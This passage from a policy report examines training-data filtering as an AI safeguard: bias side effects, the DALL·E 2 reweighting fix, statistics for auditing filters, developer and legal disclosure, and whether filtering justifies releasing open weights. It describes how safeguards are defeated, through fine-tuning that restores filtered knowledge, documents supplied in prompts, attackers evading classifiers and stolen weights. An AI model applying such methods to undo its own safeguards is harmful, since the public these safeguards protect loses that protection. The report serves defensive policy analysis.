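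Welbl and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since they trained models from scratch on filtered data and found extra loss on text by and about minority groups. Their comparison may understate the full effect of filtering, because they trained the "unfiltered" model on C4, from which the word list had already removed 42% of the African American English.

Toxicity filtering can reduce some of a model's stereotypes about a group and still make the model worse at processing text written by that group. Trhlik and colleagues found that removing toxic sentences from the training data made small models less likely to prefer stereotyped statements.

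### The DALL·E 2 correction

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a case in which developers noticed that a filter had changed how often a group appeared, and largely fixed it. To keep violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for its image generator, OpenAI set its classifiers to catch nearly all of them, even if that meant many false positives, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images were neither violent nor sexual.

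OpenAI then trained two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, with and without the filters. Asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men. The filters had caused a similar shift in the training captions, making the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased as well. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* names the same two causes.

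To correct the shift, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more influence in training. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered collections, to guess which collection each image x came from. The weight of an image is then

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

and training multiplies the image's loss by that weight. If a kind of image has become rarer, the classifier leans towards "unfiltered" when it sees one, and the weight rises above 1.

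For example, suppose a collection starts with 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and a filter removes 14% and 6% of them.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pictures after filtering | 860 | 940 |
| Share of the filtered collection | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| P(unfiltered \| x) | 50 / (50 + 47.8) = 51.1% | 50 / (50 + 52.2) = 48.9% |
| Weight | 1.047 | 0.957 |
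| Pictures × weight | 900 | 900 |

Developers do not have to design the classifier to detect women or men, so the method can also correct shifts they had not thought to check. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier because a strong one might have learned to copy the original filters, and the aim was to detect only the broad kinds of image that had become rarer.

With the weights applied, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1% in either direction. After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed the bias. The company describes word frequency as only a rough stand-in for bias. It aimed only to undo the filter's effect, so the corrected model should still draw more male than female chief executives, as the unfiltered one did.

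Developers could in principle weight text in the same way, but weights can only increase the influence of documents that survived the filter. In C4, weighting could restore African American English to its original share, but the model would still train on none of the sentences in which its speakers use words on the blocklist, because the filter removed every document that contained one.

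## How filtering decisions are audited and justified

OpenAI could correct its image filter because it had both the filtered and unfiltered images and could train a model on each. Outsiders usually have neither, so they have to trust the developer's account of what a filter removes and keeps. A few figures and a few thousand labelled documents would let them check, but developers publish very little of this, and some of it would be dangerous to publish. An audit also shows only how well a filter works, so a developer who wants to justify using the filter has to argue separately that the benefit is worth the loss.

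### What an auditor needs

| What the developer provides | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| A written definition of the unwanted text, with borderline examples | Label documents by the same standard as the developer |
| The filter and its threshold | Run the filter on a public corpus |
| The share of text removed at each stage | Turn error rates into numbers of documents |
| Error rates on a labelled random sample, broken down by group | See whose harmless text the filter removes |
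| Two small models, trained with and without the filter | See whether the filter changed what a model learns |

Dangerous content is harder to define than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers of real products have to draw precise boundaries, which usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit. They avoided the problem by targeting the WMDP test, which is reasonable for an experiment. But an auditor can't use a list of exam questions to decide whether a web page about growing viruses for vaccines should count as dangerous. If two experts often disagree about such pages, the filter's error rates will depend on which of them labelled the pages.

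### One audit worked through

Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, and a filter divides them in the same proportions as the two-stage filter that O'Brien and colleagues applied to their midtraining data. The word list flags 9.36 million documents. The classifier clears 4.40 million of these, and the filter removes the other 4.96 million. The remaining 90.64 million never reach the classifier. The sample results below are invented.

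Precision is the easiest error rate to estimate, because auditors only have to read removed documents. To estimate a share p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, they need a random sample of about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Auditors don't know the proportion p in advance, so they assume 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample. A margin of error of three percentage points then requires 1,068 documents, a margin of five points requires 385, and a margin of one point requires 9,604. The formula doesn't include the size of the corpus, so 1,068 documents would be enough whether the filter had removed five million or 500 million.

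Recall takes more work, because auditors have to look for unwanted text among the documents that the filter kept.

| Part of the corpus | Documents | Sample | Unwanted in sample | Estimated unwanted documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 4.96 million | 1,068 | 427 | 1.98 million |
| Flagged, then cleared | 4.40 million | 1,000 | 10 | 44,000 |
| Never flagged | 90.64 million | 1,000 | 0 | 0 to 272,000 |

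Precision is 427 / 1,068, or about 40%. The upper limit in the last row comes from the rule of thumb that if auditors find nothing in n random documents, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/n, which is 0.3% here. Since 0.3% of 90.64 million is 272,000 documents, the filter's recall could be anywhere from 86% to 98%, depending on how many of those exist. Sampling 6,000 never-flagged documents and again finding nothing would raise the lower figure to 96%. Auditors should therefore spend most of their effort on text that the filter never flagged, which is also where the published tests of *Deep Ignorance* are weakest.

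Labelling mistakes also matter most in the sample of documents that the filter kept. If an expert wrongly labels one in 200 harmless documents as unwanted, a sample of 1,000 will produce about five false hits. Scaled up to the full dataset, those would inflate the estimate of missed documents by about 450,000, so a second expert should check every hit.

Random sampling stops being practical when the target is very rare. If a filter keeps 100 million documents and 5,000 of them are harmful, auditors would have to read about 20,000 kept documents to expect to find one. They could instead plant known harmful documents in the corpus, in several languages and formats, and count how many the filter catches. The planted documents would have to closely resemble real ones, because Anthropic's prompted classifier looked better than it was when tested on synthetic documents.

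Measuring a filter's errors by group requires a separate sample for each group. Suppose two million of the pages come from one region, and the filter removes 200,000 of them. The main sample of removed documents would include only about 43 from that region. If a further sample of 385 of the region's removed pages showed that 90% were harmless, the region would have lost about 9% of its harmless text, compared with about 3% for the rest of the corpus. Languages also need separate samples, because a word list written in English could have excellent recall in English but miss the same facts in Turkish. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the many languages of web text among the reasons that filtering is hard.

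The total is about 8,500 documents. Experts would need about 700 hours to review them at five minutes each, which any company that can pay for a large training run could afford.

The paired experiment is less precise than the document counts. If scores vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of σ, and auditors train r models with the filter and r without it, the standard error of the difference is

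σ × √(2 / r)

Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation in scores between repeated training runs could reach two points in small models. At that level, a comparison of one filtered model with one unfiltered model would have a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. The margin would fall to 3.2 points with three models of each kind and 1.8 with ten. An auditor with a modest budget could confirm the fall of about 12 points that O'Brien and colleagues measured, but could easily miss a two-point loss in school biology.

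### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers they cite gave precise details of their filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that developers vary widely in how much they share about safeguards.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026 runs to more than 150 pages but describes the safety filter for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, in one paragraph. The paragraph names the kinds of text that the developers removed but doesn't give the filter's threshold, its error rate or the share of text removed. The developers leave filters for individual harms to future models, which suggests that they did not specifically filter out weapons-related text. About 35 pages cover tests of the finished model, from which readers can learn a lot about how Beam behaves but not what the filter contributed.

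Researchers often disclose more because they are trying to explain an experiment. Tice and colleagues filtered out writing about AI, and they report what share of documents they flagged and how they replaced them. They explain that they accepted many false positives so that the filter would miss fewer documents, and they say their rules are probably unsuitable for training a commercial model. Outsiders therefore have enough information to dispute these choices.

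Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published unusually specific results for a commercial model in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from the training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to keep its general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Successes fell by about a tenth and failures doubled, so the difference can sound small or large depending on which figure is reported. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

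How long the filter's effect lasts depends partly on when Moonshot removed the data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, says Moonshot removed it from the midtraining data and reused the existing base model instead of pretraining a new one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* likewise calls the model a post-trained version of Kimi K3. The new model had therefore already learned whatever the original pretraining corpus contained about hacking. The filter may have limited the model's practice more than its knowledge, in which case someone could probably restore the ability with little effort. Comparing unmodified models can't show whether that is the case.

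Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised Moonshot's frankness but noted that nobody outside the company could check its numbers before it released the weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release in early November. Outsiders can now test the filtered model, but to measure what the filter did, they would also need the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has good reason to keep private.

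### What the law requires

California and the European Union both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the resulting disclosures. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer got them, and any cleaning or filtering. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

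Early disclosures have been vague. Orr notes that OpenAI's statement for California lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. xAI, which makes the Grok models, argues that California's law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to disclose as little as possible.

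Orr argues that more detailed summaries would not fix the main problem, because they describe what is in a dataset without explaining why. Developers build datasets through improvised decisions, then describe the process as a tidy sequence of steps. Readers can't see that anyone considered an alternative, so they have nothing to contest. This is a good criticism of how developers report filters. For example, "We removed harmful content" hides the choice between losing a million harmless biology papers and letting through a thousand dangerous ones.

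A developer's reasons for using a filter don't show whether it works, though, and nothing in Orr's account suggests that either law requires developers to report how often their filters are wrong. For a safety filter, error rates and a short explanation of the threshold would probably be more useful than a longer list of data sources.

### Checking a filter without publishing the hazard

An auditor of a weapons filter has to read the text it removed, which is the text the developer least wants to circulate. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. Publishing them would have given attackers a collection already sorted by subject.

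Withholding the removed documents gives limited protection when a developer has trained on a version of a public corpus and released the filtering code, because a determined person could probably reconstruct much of the removed set. A released classifier is also a hazard, because people can use it to find dangerous documents in any other corpus. A developer who keeps both the corpus and the filter private can protect the material much better, but outsiders can then check almost nothing.

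One compromise is to give a few trusted people access. The makers of WMDP already share the papers behind their biology test only with researchers who register. For a commercial corpus, auditors could work inside the company and take away only their counts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper on GovAI's website, recommends embedded assessment for risks that depend on a company's internal systems, and a filter is such a system. Before the audit, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the filter and corpus, so that auditors could later confirm that they had examined the ones used in training.

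Government institutes could do the same work. NIST, the US standards agency, has published results from British and American government evaluators who tested Kimi K3. The model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. The evaluators tested a finished model rather than its training data, but institutes like these are better placed than most academics to handle dangerous documents.

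Developers can also publish a good deal without any special arrangement. They could release a sample of the harmless documents that their filter wrongly removed, after an expert had checked each one. They could also run the same pipeline on a harmless subject, such as medicine, which Rathi and Radford chose, and publish everything. Auditors would still need access to find out how many dangerous documents the weapons filter missed.

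### The argument for using a filter

Even a filter that passes its audit needs a justification. The argument for filtering out a subject has four premises:

1. A model that knew the subject would make serious harm more likely.
2. The filter makes that harm less likely.
3. What people lose through the filter matters less than the harm it prevents.
4. No milder measure would do as well.

The last three can be written as two inequalities. Let H(S) be the expected harm with a set of safeguards S already in place, f the filter, m any milder measure, and c the loss that each one causes. The filter is justified if

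H(S) − H(S + f) > c_f

and, for every m,

H(S) − H(S + f) − c_f > H(S) − H(S + m) − c_m

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and weighing deaths against lost research involves a moral judgement as well as an estimate. The inequalities are still useful because they compare the filter with the safeguards a model would have without it, rather than with no safeguards. GovAI's review, published in August 2026, treats filtering as one of five current practices against extreme misuse, alongside post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before deployment.

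*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, shows how a developer could use evidence to support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. A hypothetical developer has testers attack the safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes to get past them, and uses the result to model how much the assistant would help people cause harm. For a filter, the developer would measure the effort needed to restore the missing knowledge or supply it in a prompt.

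The first premise needs its own evidence, and test scores provide only some of it. Beam scored 48.5% on a molecular biology test on which 33% is better than the median expert. But its developers point out that the test covers routine laboratory knowledge and can't show whether the model would help someone complete an experiment. Trials comparing what people can do with and without the model would provide better evidence.

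*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers struggle to predict what a filter will achieve, because researchers don't understand well enough how training data produces abilities. Small trial models may lack the dangerous ability altogether, so a developer of a very large model has to commit to a filter partly by extrapolating from smaller ones.

### Hosted models and open weights

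The same filter can prevent much more harm in one setting than another. Suppose a company hosts a model on its own servers, its classifiers and monitoring stop 95% of dangerous uses, and a filter alone would prevent 40%. If the two work independently and the harm without any safeguards is 100, adding the filter would reduce harm from 5 to 3. Without the classifiers and monitoring, the same filter would reduce harm from 100 to 60.

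| | Harm without the filter | Harm with the filter | Prevented by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, with working classifiers | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Open-weight model, with classifiers switched off | 100 | 60 | 40 |

If the science lost to filtering is worth 10 on this scale, the filter is justified for the open-weight model but not for the hosted one. Jerry Wei's doubts about filtering came from the hosted setting, and Kyle O'Brien's support for it came from the open-weight setting.

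The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. People skilled enough to get past a classifier may already know what the filter removed, so the filter would prevent less than 2. On the other hand, someone could steal a hosted model's weights, which would make the classifiers useless. O'Brien and colleagues add that classifiers are unlikely to block every attack, so missing knowledge can help as a second barrier even for a hosted model.

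For the open-weight model, 40 is probably too high, because attackers can restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning it. If three quarters of serious attackers did so, the filter would prevent only 10, and its benefits and drawbacks would be about equal.

### Can a filter justify releasing the weights?

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available for open-weight models but warns developers not to rely on it alone. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on safety research priorities, similarly described curating training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model. They also called for research on tamper-resistant unlearning and on how society can cope when prevention fails.

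Calling filtering the defence that is "hardest to strip out" only compares it with weak alternatives, so it doesn't show that a filtered model is safe to release. Developers can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so they should test the filtered model as a capable attacker would use it, after fine-tuning on relevant text and with documents and search tools available. None of the defences in *Deep Ignorance* held up against fine-tuning followed by supplied documents. The filter may have helped to justify release if the model is still acceptably safe in the developer's test, but good scores before tampering don't justify releasing a model that isn't.

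The benefits of releasing weights also belong in the calculation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the common defence that more researchers can then audit a model and find its weaknesses, though attackers can also modify it in secret. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure old software that gets little attention. Filtering out hacking knowledge could reduce that benefit along with the risk, because people must find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it.

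Developers often justify a release by comparing it with what is already available. Beam's developers rated their model's effect as "Limited" in four areas of serious risk, meaning the model does not materially add to the threat posed by comparable open models. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

This kind of comparison is reasonable for a single release, since removing knowledge from one model achieves little if attackers can download another that has it. But it also weakens the case for every filter. If each developer skips filtering because the others have, dangerous knowledge stays available in all of their models, and the standard loosens whenever someone releases a stronger model. The group that met in Singapore proposed research on shared filters for weapons-related content, which would help if most developers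 adopted them. A shared filter would also need only one thorough audit, though every developer using it would miss the same text.

### Giving vetted users the knowledge back

Filtering harms legitimate science less if the people who need the removed knowledge can still get it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train dual-use material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, while an adversary would find this expensive. The developer's advantage is mostly that it has already collected and sorted the removed text, since the training itself costs about the same for anyone.

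O'Brien's proposal to give registered biologists a restored version makes most sense for a hosted model, because the company can record what they do and withdraw access if someone abuses it. The restored model still needs classifiers, because otherwise an attacker with a stolen account could get everything the filter withheld.

With open weights, vetting users only works if the restored model stays on a server. A single leaked copy would make the filter pointless, and no one could trace or retract that copy. The developer could release the filtered weights to everyone and host the restored model for approved users, although those users would lose some of the independence that people want from open models.

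Vetting also moves the hard decision to whoever approves the applications. A company will find it easiest to approve people at well-known universities and drug firms. A scientist at a small laboratory in a poor country may have a better reason to need the model and less paperwork to prove it. The company could at least make any such imbalance visible by publishing approval rates by country and type of institution, and it could give rejected applicants a way to appeal.

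### Who decides what to remove

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, rates filtering as the hardest method of control to misuse. Filtering takes enormous computing resources, expertise and access to the whole training process. But it also changes a model more fundamentally than the other methods do, since the model can't produce the missing information unless someone trains the model on it or provides it.

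The organisations that can afford to pretrain a large model, and the governments that can put pressure on them, are best placed to censor on a large scale, and users might never notice. If a model refuses to discuss a massacre, users can at least tell that someone has restricted the subject, but a model trained without any account of the massacre may simply respond that it has no information about such an event. The risk of unnoticed censorship is the best reason to require developers to publish the definition of every filter, even if they keep the removed text secret.

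A related objection is that companies make these decisions alone, although other people bear the consequences. A hospital patient benefits if a model can't help anyone spread a disease, but is harmed if filtering delays researchers in finding a treatment. Neither the patient nor the researchers have any say in the company's threshold. Governments may take over some of the decision. In October 2026, China released draft export controls for public comment. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software vulnerabilities. Companies could do something similar on a smaller scale by publishing a filter's definition for comment before training.

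Developers also make a decision when they leave text in, and they explain it even less, so the objection doesn't show that they should never filter. It is much weaker against removing instructions for weapons, which almost nobody defends spreading, than against removing "toxic" or "low-quality" writing, where reasonable people disagree about the definition and some groups lose far more text than others. Developers owe the fullest public explanation for the filters people disagree about most. They can also document those filters openly, because samples of removed insults or badly written web pages, unlike samples of removed weapons instructions, would not help anyone build a weapon.
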